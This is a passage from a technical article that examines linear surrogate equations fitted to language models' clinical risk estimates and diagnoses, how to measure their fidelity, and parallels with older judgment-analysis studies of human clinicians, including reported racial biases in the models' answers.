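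The other case is uric acid, a waste product in the blood that tends to be higher in people with heart disease. GPT-4's coefficient is 0.035 (0.014 to 0.056) and Claude's is 0.053 (0.038 to 0.069). Gemini's is −0.046, which Han and colleagues read as a reversed relationship, but its corrected interval includes zero. Across the middle half of the Biobank participants, uric acid would change Gemini's answer by less than a tenth of a percentage point. It seems safer to conclude that uric acid has almost no effect on Gemini's answer when the prompt also lists 19 other risk factors.

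The surrogate's coefficients also depend on which other risk factors the prompt lists. Han and colleagues gave GPT-4 shorter lists of risk factors and fitted a new surrogate for each list. Being male adds 6.2 points with the full list but 13.5 with the shortest, while the coefficient for diabetes falls from 14.6 to 10.8. The coefficient for waist-hip ratio ranges from 0.126 to 1.842 across the lists. GPT-4 itself must have answered differently, because the features are independent and leaving one out of the regression alone would hardly have changed the other coefficients. Each coefficient therefore describes GPT-4's answers to prompts with a particular list of risk factors. Han and colleagues describe the trends as similar across lists, which is fair for the signs of the coefficients but not for their sizes.

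The cardiovascular surrogates fit the language models' own answers with R² values from 0.683 to 0.876. The lowest value is probably Gemini's, since its confidence intervals are wide and its coefficients are small. The interval widths also imply that the surrogates' predictions typically differ from the models' answers by about 5 to 7 percentage points. That is accurate enough to establish that diabetes strongly affects GPT-4's answers, but not to replace the model's answer about an individual patient.

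### Comparison with real outcomes

Han and colleagues next applied the surrogates to 357,113 UK Biobank participants, 22,866 of whom had a heart attack or an ischemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery) within ten years. They measured performance with the *C-index*, which is how often the equation gave the higher risk to the person who had the event earlier, among pairs of people for whom that order is known. A C-index of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

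The GPT-4 surrogate had a C-index of 0.736, which was 0.010 higher than that of the Pooled Cohort Equations, a standard American risk calculator (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.008 to 0.011). The surrogates of Claude and Gemini scored 0.740 and 0.732. The GPT-4 surrogate did remarkably well on real patients for an equation derived entirely from a language model's answers about imaginary ones. However, its advantage over the Pooled Cohort Equations seems to come from using more risk factors. When Han and colleagues restricted it to the same risk factors, excluding race, it scored 0.003 lower than the Pooled Cohort Equations. *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment* (Mensah, 2026) also notes that cardiologists have moved on from the Pooled Cohort Equations to a newer, race-free set called PREVENT.

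The C-index measures only one part of accuracy because it depends on the order of the predicted risks, not their size. The GPT-4 surrogate predicted an average risk of 13.7%, while 6.4% of the participants had an event. Part of that gap may come from the prompt, which asked about "cardiovascular disease", a broader category than the events counted.

Han and colleagues argue that a surrogate has to predict real outcomes well, because poor predictions would suggest that the approximation failed. They confuse accuracy with fidelity, since a faithful surrogate of a bad model also predicts badly. Good predictions don't show that the approximation succeeded either. The three surrogates have almost the same C-index, even though their coefficients for diabetes are 14.6, 8.3 and 4.9. If Gemini's equation had been mislabeled as GPT-4's, the Biobank comparison would not have revealed the mistake.

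### Kidney function and race

The kidney experiment produced a clearer result because there was a published formula to compare the models with. Doctors estimate the *glomerular filtration rate*, which is how fast the kidneys filter blood, from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. The standard 2009 formula, CKD-EPI, also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Mensah writes that this factor artificially raised the estimates for people of African descent. A 2021 consensus statement recommended formulas without it.

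Researchers had already asked language models how to calculate the filtration rate, and the models had often recommended the old race-based formula. But a model can recite a scoring rule without following it, as happened with the Geneva checklist, and its recitation can't tell us how much race changes the number it gives for a patient. To find out, Han and colleagues generated 20,000 patients described by age, sex, creatinine and race (White or Black), and asked each model for one estimate per patient. They then fitted an equation with the same shape as the 2009 formula:

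eGFR = μ × min(S/α, 1)^β₁ × max(S/α, 1)^β₂ × γ^age × δ (if female) × ε (if Black).

Here eGFR is the estimated filtration rate, S is creatinine, and α is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. The two creatinine terms allow its effect to be different above and below α. Taking logarithms gives a sum, which linear regression can fit:

ln eGFR = ln μ + β₁ ln min(S/α, 1) + β₂ ln max(S/α, 1) + age × ln γ + female × ln δ + Black × ln ε.

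This is an ordinary linear surrogate with the logarithm of the model's estimate as its output. Exponentiating the coefficient for race gives the multiplier ε. The table compares the results with the published formulas.

| | Multiplier if Black | Multiplier if female | Creatinine exponent above α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula | 1.159 | 1.018 | −1.209 |
| 2021 formula | none | 1.012 | −1.200 |
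| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 1.187 | −1.054 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 1.054 | −1.085 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 1.056 | −1.355 |

GPT-4's answers were about 15% higher for Black patients than for otherwise identical White patients, almost the same increase as in the abandoned formula. Claude's were 23% higher, which is more than the formula added, and Gemini's were less than 1% higher. All three confidence intervals are narrow, and none is wider than GPT-4's, which runs from 14.9% to 15.8%.

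The form borrowed from the published formulas suits the race adjustment, which is a multiplication. A factor of 1.159 adds about 5 units to an estimate of 30 and 16 units to an estimate of 100. A surrogate that added a fixed amount for race would have given some average of these increases, which would have changed with the mix of patients. The borrowed form also made every coefficient comparable with a published number, so we can tell that GPT-4 was not just calculating the 2009 formula. Its race multiplier agrees with that formula, but its multiplier for women is 1.187 instead of 1.018. GPT-4's estimates also averaged 111.7, well above the averages of 92.7 and 97.4 from the two published formulas. The three surrogates had R² values between 0.840 and 0.957.

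The multiplier describes how much the answers differ between Black and White patients, but not how the model arrives at the difference. If Claude estimated a White patient's filtration rate at 52, it would typically estimate about 64 for a Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex. A rate that stays below 60 is one of the criteria for chronic kidney disease, so the Black patient's disease might go undiagnosed.

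*Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* illustrates how much such a factor matters among Amsterdam residents. With the 2009 formula, participants of Ghanaian origin had filtration rates 3.2 units higher on average than participants of non-African descent. Without the race factor, their rates were 10.4 units lower, and more of them met the definition of chronic kidney disease.

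### Stroke and lung function

The stroke experiment repeated the cardiovascular one with 19 risk factors. This time the signs of all the coefficients agreed across the three models, and R² was between 0.801 and 0.876, but the sizes of the coefficients still differed. Atrial fibrillation, a common cause of stroke, adds 9.8 points in Claude's surrogate, twice as much as diabetes, but only 4.0 points in GPT-4's, about half as much as diabetes. Despite these differences, all three surrogates ranked patients in Biobank data about as well as the Framingham stroke score, an established calculator. Their C-indexes were between 0.711 and 0.713, compared with 0.712 for the Framingham score.

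For lung function, Han and colleagues asked the three models for three quantities: the total volume of air a person can breathe out, the volume breathed out in the first second, and the peak flow. They fitted separate surrogates for men and women, 18 in all, with R² between 0.721 and 0.979. The coefficient for Black race was negative in all 18. Professional guidelines have also rejected this kind of adjustment. If doctors expect a Black patient to breathe out less air, they can mistake a damaged lung for a normal one.

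A model's race effect on one question may not generalize to another, so testing only one could give a misleading picture of its racial bias. Gemini's kidney estimates showed almost no race effect, but its estimates of the volume breathed out in the first second were 0.36 litres lower for Black men than for White men of the same age and height. GPT-4 was inconsistent even within the lung tests. For Black men, it lowered the volume of the first second by 0.26 litres but the total volume, which includes that first second, by only 0.01 litres.

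### A local surrogate for preeclampsia

Cristofor and colleagues asked how closely language models agree with a clinical model whose weights are known, the Fetal Medicine Foundation's validated calculator for preeclampsia risk. They ran the calculator on the same 129 pregnancies that they had described to the eight language models. They then fitted the same kind of local surrogate to the calculator and to each language model, and compared the coefficients for the 22 features.

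The language models did better on the direction of effects than on their size. GPT's coefficients had the same sign as the calculator's for 20 of the 22 features (90.9%), and Mistral's did for 11 (50%), as expected by chance. To compare sizes, Cristofor and colleagues calculated an R² between each model's coefficients and the calculator's. Claude had the highest value, 0.59, and Grok the lowest, −0.366, which means that Grok's coefficients predicted the calculator's less accurately than the average of the calculator's coefficients would. Some mismatches involved important findings. Gemini gave almost no weight to mean arterial pressure, which has the largest coefficient in the calculator, and Copilot reversed the effects of two placental proteins measured in the mother's blood.

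Cristofor and colleagues combine these measures into a "fidelity score", which measures agreement with the calculator, not fidelity as defined here. They don't report how well each surrogate reproduces the answers of the language model it describes, so a wrong sign could be the language model's mistake or an artifact of the surrogate. Artifacts are a real possibility because there is only one answer per pregnancy, and it is often rounded. The ranking of the eight models may also be unreliable, because the queries seem to be dated before some of the named versions were released. Because the surrogates are local, they can't be used to predict how the models would assess a woman with high blood pressure who has had preeclampsia before.

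In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025) built a different kind of local surrogate and tried it on tasks including gastroenterology case studies. They ask the model for a diagnosis, its probability, and a list of reasons with a weight for each. They then change the weights slightly, give them back to the model, ask for a new probability, and fit a linear regression to the results. The features are therefore the weights of the model's stated reasons, not facts about the patient. A large coefficient for "abdominal pain" would mean that the probability rises when the model is told to give the pain more weight, but we couldn't learn from it what the model would answer for a patient without pain.

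### Surrogates of diagnoses

Surrogates fitted to actual diagnoses are less common, and not all of them are linear. For example, *Large language models as synthetic clinical experts to inform longitudinal rare-disease modeling* (2026) trains neural networks to reproduce language models' judgements about which type of spinal muscular atrophy (an inherited muscle disease) a patient has.

*Dementia Through Different Eyes* (Peled-Cohen, Zadok and colleagues, 2025) fitted a linear surrogate to language models' judgments of dementia. The study used 514 transcripts of people describing a picture of a kitchen scene, a common test of thinking and language. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro classified each speaker as healthy or having dementia. GPT-4o also coded each transcript on 38 yes-or-no features, such as whether the speaker used a rich vocabulary. The surrogate was a logistic regression that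 used these features to predict the three models' majority vote.

The largest effects were plausible. Disfluencies, such as broken-off sentences, had a coefficient of 2.16 in log-odds, and a rich vocabulary had one of −1.46. The first coefficient means that disfluencies multiply the odds of a "dementia" answer by 8.7 compared with a transcript that has the same other features but no disfluencies. If the probability would otherwise have been 10%, it becomes 49%. Peled-Cohen and colleagues instead say that the models were about nine times more likely to answer "dementia" than "healthy" when disfluencies were present, but in this example the two answers are about equally likely.

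To measure the fit they used *McFadden's R²*, a version of R² for yes-or-no outcomes:

1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted equation) / (log-likelihood of an equation that gives every case the same probability).

The pseudo-R² tends to be lower than ordinary R², and 0.2 to 0.4 already counts as a strong fit. It was 0.527 for the language models' votes, 0.209 for the clinical diagnoses and 0.058 for the votes of lay readers. The features explain the models' votes much better than the clinical diagnoses. The 0.527 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers selected the features and measured the fit on the same transcripts. GPT-4o also both marked disfluencies and voted on the diagnosis. If it was more likely to mark disfluencies in transcripts it would classify as dementia, the features would already contain part of its verdict.

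The study found that, among 88 transcripts where the language models disagreed with both the clinicians and the lay readers, the models always predicted "healthy" when signs such as hesitation, repetition and grammatical errors were absent. The models may therefore miss early dementia in people who still speak fluently.

McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, had ten models released between 2023 and 2025 diagnose 1,152 invented patients. The introductory sentences varied the patient's gender, race, age, income, English proficiency and place of residence, while the description of the symptoms stayed identical. Half of the cases were clear examples of anorexia, and the models diagnosed them as anorexia almost every time. The other half were ambiguous, and for these McCalla and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that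 predicted the models' diagnoses from the patient's background.

In this regression, the odds of a diagnosis of depression were 6.09 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (95% confidence interval 5.13 to 7.24), and 9.57 times as high for Latino patients. The odds ratio for Black patients was above 1 in all ten models, ranging from 2.69 to 11.72. Women were less likely than men to be diagnosed with depression or anorexia. Researchers have found the opposite bias in human clinicians, who tend to overlook anorexia in men and to diagnose depression more readily in women.

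The odds ratio of 6.09 comes from an equation with one coefficient for race and one for gender. When McCalla and colleagues allowed the effect of race to differ between men and women, the odds ratio for Black men compared with White men was 0.48, so Black men were less likely to be diagnosed with depression. The models diagnosed depression in about half of the White men but in none of the White women, across 720 answers. Together with the overall rates, this implies that they diagnosed it in roughly a third of the Black men and nine in ten of the Black women. The 6.09 combines a moderate decrease among men with a very large increase among women, so it isn't accurate for either group.

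## Measuring how closely the surrogate follows the model

The odds ratio of 6.09 was inaccurate for both Black men and Black women, but the equation alone does not show this. Researchers can find such problems only by comparing the surrogate's outputs with the target model's answers. The result depends on which cases they compare and which measure they use.

### R² on new cases

The usual measure of fidelity is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals to the sum of squared distances between the target model's answers and their average. Eshbaugh calls the R² of the best linear approximation the *linearity score*, because it measures how much of a network's behaviour a linear equation can reproduce. As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy data from the curve y = x·sin(x). The network learned the curve well, with an R² of 0.98, but its linearity score was −0.01,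 so the linear surrogate predicted the network's answers no better than their average would.

A researcher should calculate R² on *held-out* cases, those not used to fit the surrogate, because least squares fits the coefficients partly to chance patterns. Even if k features have nothing to do with the answers to n cases, R² on those same cases will average k/(n − 1). With 20 features and 41 cases, that is 0.5. With the 20 features and 20,000 patients of the cardiovascular experiment, it is 0.001, so it hardly matters that Han and colleagues don't mention held-out cases. Held-out cases matter more for flexible surrogates. *SAILS* (2026), which fits smooth curves to a model's local effects, reports R² values of 0.999 or higher on the fitting cases and warns that one cannot detect overfitting from such scores.

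All replies about one patient have to stay on the same side of the split. If seven of a patient's ten replies go into the fitting data and three into the test data, the surrogate is tested on a patient whose answer it was already fitted to. The same applies to edited versions of one clinical note.

Held-out cases should also resemble the cases the surrogate is meant to describe. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, therefore distinguishes the distribution of cases used for fitting from the one used for evaluation. Han and colleagues' R² values are for simulated patients whose risk factors are independent. Real patients' risk factors tend to occur together, so the surrogates could follow the language models either more closely or less closely among them. The UK Biobank comparison can't show which, because it used the patients' outcomes instead of the language models' answers.

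### Errors in percentage points

R² compares the surrogate's errors with the spread of the target model's answers, so it changes when the spread changes. Suppose a surrogate misses every answer by 5 percentage points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Among patients whose answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, R² is 1 − 25/225, or 0.89. Among patients whose answers have a standard deviation of 7 points, R² is 1 − 25/49, or 0.49, although the surrogate is just as close to the target model.

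The *mean absolute error*, the average size of the residuals with their signs ignored, is 5 points in both groups. A doctor can also judge it more easily because it is in the same units as the prediction. However, an error of 5 points may be small for a model whose answers range from 0% to 90% but make the surrogate useless for a model whose answers all lie between 2% and 12%. Because each measure has a weakness, it makes sense to report both.

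### Errors in subgroups

Any overall error is an average of the errors in different groups of patients, weighted by group size, so a small group has little influence on it. If 5% of patients have had a previous clot, and the surrogate differs from the model by 20 points for them and by 5 points for everyone else, the mean squared error is 0.05 × 400 + 0.95 × 25 = 43.75, which corresponds to a typical error of 6.6 points. If the model's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, R² is still 0.89.

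Burger found a similar pattern in an experiment with artificial data, using local surrogates built around 50 points where a neural network's predicted probability was close to 50%. The surrogates' mean squared error was 0.109 very near these points, about twice the 0.054 for the whole neighbourhood. Only 4.3% of the test cases lay that close, so the overall figure mostly reflected cases farther away, where the surrogates fitted better.

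Fidelity can also drop sharply outside the range used for fitting. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices and fitted a linear surrogate to it, using only the middle 80% of incomes for both. Fidelity (R²) was about 0.65 within that range and in the highest-income tenth, but only 0.289 in the lowest-income tenth. Eshbaugh takes this as evidence that the network is highly nonlinear at low incomes. Another possible explanation is that the network's predictions vary less there, which would lower R² even if the surrogate's errors were no larger. The mean absolute error between network and surrogate would help distinguish these explanations, but Eshbaugh doesn't report it.

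The surrogate's error in predicting real prices was about 9% smaller than the network's in the highest-income tenth, but about 38% larger in the middle range. Fidelity was nearly the same in both ranges, so it did not show whether the surrogate or the network was more accurate.

A subgroup check can miss errors if it only measures whether the surrogate is too high or too low on average. Least squares, like ordinary logistic regression, makes that average error zero on the fitting cases for every group defined by a yes-or-no feature with its own coefficient. In the embolism example, one of the three equations required the surrogate's outputs for the two surgery patients to add up to the same total as the model's answers. A regression with one coefficient for race and one for gender will therefore look right on average for Black patients and for men, even if it is badly wrong for Black men.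 The check has to cover combinations of features or measure the size of the errors regardless of direction.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) also recommends reporting *coverage*, the fraction of test cases where the fit is acceptable, and flagging regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. In the example with previous clots, a researcher who accepts errors of up to 10 points would report 95% coverage and name the group that makes up the other 5%.

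### Agreement at the decision threshold

Doctors often use a probability to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to prescribe a statin at a ten-year risk of 7.5%. A surrogate error of 5 percentage points doesn't change that decision if the target model's prediction is 40%, but it can reverse the decision if the prediction is 6%. The researcher should also count how often the two models' predictions fall on the same side of the threshold.

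The count can mislead when few patients are above the threshold. Suppose the target model puts 100 of 1,000 patients above it, and the surrogate puts 60 of those 100 and 20 others above it. The two agree on 940 patients, or 94%, but the surrogate misses 40 of the 100 patients who would be treated under the target model. A surrogate that put nobody above the threshold would still reach 90% agreement. Reporting the two kinds of disagreement separately, here 40 and 20, avoids this problem.

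### The ceiling set by the target model's own noise

A surrogate gives one output per patient, so at best it can match the target model's average answer for that patient. If the answers vary between runs, even a perfect surrogate will have an R² below 1. Let V be the variance of these average answers across patients, and s the variance of replies to the same patient. The highest R² that a surrogate can reach against single replies is

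V / (V + s).

Neuroscientists who fit regressions to brain recordings call this limit the *noise ceiling*. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* explains how to estimate it by repeating the same experiment several times, which for a language model means sending the same prompts again. The correlation between two runs estimates V/(V + s), which is the ceiling. If two runs have a correlation of 0.87, a surrogate can reach an R² of up to 0.87. One run accounts for only about three quarters of the variation in the other, because both runs contain noise and the surrogate's outputs do not.

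The ceiling can differ a lot between models and between questions. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* (2026) had three models answer two survey questions as each of 340 respondents, ten times per respondent. The intraclass correlation, which estimates roughly the same ratio, was 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both questions. For GPT-5.4-mini it was 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other. A surrogate with an R² of 0.58 would be close to the best possible for GPT-5.4-mini on the question with the lower correlation, but poor for Gemini. Medical predictions may have different ceilings, so researchers have to measure the ceiling for each task.

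Averaging K replies per patient raises the ceiling to V/(V + s/K). Ten replies, for example, raise a ceiling of 0.60 to 0.94. We can therefore use repeated replies for some of the held-out patients to measure how much of the surrogate's error is noise in the target model.

The formula assumes that the noise is independent from patient to patient, which isn't always true. In *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, GPT-4 scored simulated patients described by 44 findings in five separate sessions, and the correlation between sessions was only 0.605. GPT-4 produced a new set of weights in each session and apparently applied them to all the patients, so the noise came mostly from differences between these sets of weights. A linear surrogate fitted to one session might have an R² close to 1, while one fitted to all five sessions together could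 reach only about 0.6.

Repeated runs also don't reveal rounding, because a model can round the same way every time. Rounding to the nearest five adds a squared error of about 5²/12, or 2.1, which corresponds to a miss of 1.4 points. Han and colleagues' surrogates typically miss the language models' answers by 5 to 7 points, so such rounding would account for less than a tenth of their squared error. Noise should also be small at temperature zero. Most of the error therefore probably comes from real departures from a linear equation.

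### What the insurance example proves

In Eshbaugh's insurance example, the surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92. When predicting real costs, the network scored 0.87, a direct linear regression 0.78, and the surrogate 0.67. The network explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in costs than the regression did. The surrogate leaves out a similar share, 8%, of the variation in the network's predictions, so it could omit nearly everything the network learned beyond a linear equation and still score 0.92. This surrogate can't show why the network predicts better than a regression.

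The surrogate did worse than the direct regression, and the drop from 0.78 to 0.67 must come either from systematic errors in the network, which the surrogate copies, or from the way Eshbaugh fitted and tested the three models. If the network predicted the average cost correctly for every kind of customer, its errors would be unrelated to the features, and fitting a linear equation to its predictions would give the same equation as fitting one to the real costs.

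Systematic errors alone seem unlikely to explain the drop of 0.11. If all the equations were least-squares fits to the same cases, the drop would have to be part of the 0.13 of the variance that the network fails to predict. A linear correction to the network would then raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which is implausibly high for insurance costs. Some of the drop probably comes from the fitting or the choice of test cases.

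### Planted flaws

Another way to test an explanation is to change the target model in a known way and see whether the explanation reveals the change. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) used this test on conventional clinical prediction models, with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, writing the surrogates rather than being the target.

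They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. They trained four kinds of model on 25 clinical features to predict two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months, which gave eight clean models. They then made three copies of each and planted one flaw in each copy, adding 24 flawed models for a total of 32. In one copy, they lowered the log-odds by 1.0 for a subgroup, such as women who had lost half of their visual field. In another, they reversed the effect of an established risk factor, such as age. In the third, they added a jump of 1.0, up or down, at an arbitrary value, such as a systolic blood pressure of 159.

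GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. In each audit, it could see only the model's predictions for patients that Astra made up, and it had to return a surrogate and a list of problems. For comparison, Liu and Yang fitted an analyst's surrogate by least squares, with curves for the continuous features and two interactions. They measured fidelity on patients who joined the trial after those used for training.

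| | GPT-6 Astra's surrogates | Analyst's surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean R² | 0.976 | 0.959 |
| Mean absolute error, in log-odds | 0.126 | 0.186 |
| Number of terms | 128 (median) | 42 |

For a patient with a predicted probability of 50%, these absolute errors equal about 3 and 5 percentage points. Both kinds of surrogate fitted neural networks worst. For those models, GPT-6 Astra had a mean R² of 0.941 and a mean absolute error of 0.269.

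The analyst's surrogates show why a high R² is not enough. Their only interactions were between age and unconsciousness and between age and a severe stroke syndrome, so they had no term for any of the eight planted subgroups. Even so, their R² was never below 0.904 for any of the 32 models. A surrogate can thus score above 0.9 while it has no way to represent a flaw that divides the predicted odds of a whole group of patients by 2.7. (The reasons why R² is so insensitive to combinations of findings belong with the discussion of interactions.)

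GPT-6 Astra listed the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, usually first. All three misses were on the same model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the smallest effect. Repeated audits of a model always agreed, so the result amounts to finding the flaw in 23 of 24 models. The test was fairly easy, because the flaws were large and the prompt named the three types of problem to report. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the flaws found all 24.

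The audits also produced many doubtful reports. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check, usually because the effect was smaller than the required 0.25 in log-odds. Most of the failures described small steps that did exist in tree-based models, with a median size of 0.15. But 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. The audits listed more problems for clean models (17.3 on average) than for flawed ones (10.0). So although the audits found nearly every planted flaw, each report still needs its own check, which is easy because it only requires more queries to the target model.

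A researcher could run a similar test on a surrogate of a language model by subtracting 20 points from the recorded answers for one subgroup, fitting the surrogate again, and checking whether the change shows up in the new equation or its residuals. The change is made to the answers because Liu and Yang added their flaws to the models' outputs. If a flaw depends on a combination of two findings, a purely additive equation would spread it over their separate coefficients, so only the residuals could reveal it.

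### What fidelity costs in readability

GPT-6 Astra's surrogates were more faithful partly because they were longer. About 25 of the 128 terms were products of two features, and others were hinges, which have no effect up to some value of a feature and a linear effect above it. Using three times as many terms as the analyst's equation reduced the unexplained variation from 4.1% to 2.4%. Liu and Yang say the result can be tested, but a clinician cannot read it at a glance. To predict the effect of a ten-year increase in age, the clinician would have to find every term that contains age and know the patient's other features.

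*Context-Adaptive Inference* expresses the trade-off as a single quantity to minimise, which amounts to

(loss of fidelity) + λ × (complexity),

where complexity could be the number of terms, and λ sets how much fidelity one will give up to remove a term. At λ = 0.001 in units of R², a term has to add at least 0.001 to R² to be worth keeping. The 86 additional terms add 0.017, or about 0.0002 each, so the shorter equation is better at this setting. At λ = 0.0001 the longer one is better. The right setting depends on the purpose. A program that searches for flaws can use 128 terms, but a person who wants to understand roughly how a model weighs the findings can't.

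### Agreement on answers and agreement on reasons

Two models can give similar answers but respond differently when the evidence changes. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on both counts. They gave each model yes-or-no questions, each with a short passage, and recorded its log-odds for "yes". Then they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. For each pair of models, they calculated the squared correlation, r², between the two models' original log-odds, and again between their changes in log-odds.

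The median r² was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the changes, so the models agreed more on the answer than on which sentences mattered. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words, r² for the changes fell to 0.168. The ceiling estimated from repeated runs was 0.913 or higher for sentences, so noise was not the main cause of the low agreement.

Much of the agreement on answers came from the difference between questions whose correct answer was "yes" and those whose correct answer was "no". Among the "yes" questions, r² was 0.498 for the answers and 0.428 for the changes. Among the "no" questions, it was 0.407 for the answers and 0.429 for the changes. When both models answered correctly, they agreed more on the changes than on the answers.

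The surrogates in this study were other language models, so the results apply to linear surrogates only by analogy. But the effect of mixing two groups is easy to reproduce. Suppose half the cases are obvious embolisms, with answers around 80%, and half are clearly healthy patients, with answers around 10%, and the standard deviation within each group is 8 points. A surrogate that outputs 80% for everyone in the first group and 10% for everyone in the second has an R² of 0.95. Within each group, its R² is zero, and it contains no information about how the target model weighs individual findings. A case set with many borderline patients is a harder and more useful test.

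High fidelity also doesn't guarantee stable coefficients. In another experiment, Burger used local surrogates to explain a model's predictions for 250 people in census data. Burger fitted each surrogate several times, shuffling the values of some or all features among similar people. The mean squared error on held-out cases stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but the feature with the largest coefficient changed in 16% to 20% of cases. It changed in 8% even when Burger drew a new sample without shuffling. Measured fidelity was therefore almost no help in choosing between the sets of coefficients.

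The sentence-deletion test has a direct equivalent for a linear surrogate. The researcher changes one finding in a held-out case, asks the target model again, and compares the change in its answer with the coefficient. In the embolism example, changing surgery shifts the model's answer by 10 or 25 points, but the surrogate always predicts 17.5. Changing leg swelling shifts it by 20 or 35 points, but the surrogate always predicts 27.5. R² is only 0.31 for these four changes, compared with 0.95 for the answers themselves.

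## What linear models of human clinicians taught

Fitting a linear equation to an expert's judgments is a much older idea than language models. In 1923 Henry Wallace proposed using linear equations to find out how corn judges made their decisions, as Dawes recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Psychologists now call the method *judgment analysis* or *policy capturing*. A judge rates many cases described by the same numerical variables, and a regression of the ratings on those variables gives the judge's "policy". Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, trace much of this research to Hammond's work on clinical judgment. A global surrogate applies the same method with a language model as the judge.

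### Hoffman and the word "paramorphic"

*The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) describes an experiment in which people judged the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information. For two of these judges, the best linear equation correlated 0.948 and 0.829 with the ratings (R² of 0.90 and 0.69). Both judges rated the same profiles again some days later, and their two sets of ratings correlated 0.876 and 0.836. These retest correlations are noise ceilings for R², so the equation left no systematic variation to explain for the first judge but missed about 18% of it for the second.

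Hoffman explained why we can't conclude that the first judge mentally adds up nine weighted scores. Suppose the equation J = X + Y predicts a judge's ratings. Then J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts them equally well, because the two expressions are always equal for positive scores. No set of ratings could show whether the judge did a simple addition or calculated squares, a product and a root.

Hoffman called an equation *paramorphic* if it reproduces judgments without describing how the judge made them. The term comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures, and mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite. The formula is correct for both minerals but doesn't show which structure a sample has.

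Hoffman also compared the fitted weights with judges' own accounts of how they judged. One psychologist described elaborate rules for judging sociability from eight personality scores, in which two pairs of scores mattered only when both scores in the pair were extreme. An equation built from these rules correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain linear equation correlated 0.91. The psychologist had also overestimated the importance of both pairs. This is a single case, but it resembles that of Claude Opus 4.8, which recited the points of the Geneva checklist perfectly and then classified patients differently from the checklist.

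### Why the equation could be more accurate than the clinician

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used records that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients. Each patient had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis and 11 scores from a questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the scores and rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The task was a demanding test for a linear equation because clinicians generally believed that this diagnosis depends on the pattern of the scores, so that adding them up would work badly.

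Goldberg fitted one equation to each psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses. The equations' predictions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the ratings, an R² of about 0.6. Han and colleagues' cardiovascular surrogates fitted the language models somewhat better.

Goldberg then compared the ratings and the equations with the diagnoses. The average correlation was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their equations, and 25 of the 29 equations were more accurate than the psychologist they came from. This wasn't a result of overfitting, because when Goldberg fitted the equations to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. The gain was small, however, and a regression fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46.

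An equation fitted to a psychologist's judgments can be more accurate than the psychologist because people are inconsistent. A psychologist who sees the same profile twice may rate it differently after a long day, and such variation can only reduce accuracy. The equation always gives the same output for the same scores. It removes this noise along with any valid patterns the psychologist recognised beyond a weighted sum, but in this task the noise had the larger effect on accuracy. Psychologists call replacing judges with their own equations *bootstrapping*, a term unrelated here to the statistical resampling method of the same name.

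The advantage disappeared when Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, and the equation fitted to the average was slightly less accurate than the average itself (0.33 against 0.35). The output of a language model at temperature zero, or the average of its replies, is more like these averaged ratings than like a single psychologist's. If the surrogate were more accurate than the model, noise would probably not be the reason.

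Goldberg summed up ten years of studies, including Goldberg's own 1968 review. For many clinical tasks, a linear equation predicted a judge's answers about as well as the judge's own repeated answers did. Even with so close a fit, clinicians may be doing more than adding. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalysed the ratings Meehl had collected and found that equations that included the scatter of a patient's scores fitted better than the linear one. The departures from the linear equation were systematic and made psychological sense, even though linear equations had fitted the same ratings well enough to outperform most of the psychologists.

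### Crude weights do nearly as well

Dawes at first explained bootstrapping much as Goldberg did. He reasoned that if experts follow valid principles inconsistently, an equation fitted to their judgments should extract those principles. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) withdrew this explanation with the words "I was wrong." He changed his mind because of a test in which the weights were random and only their signs were chosen sensibly. Dawes had a computer generate 10,000 such equations for each prediction task. The table shows each method's correlation with the real outcomes, from Dawes's 1979 article.

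| Task | Human judges | Equations of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
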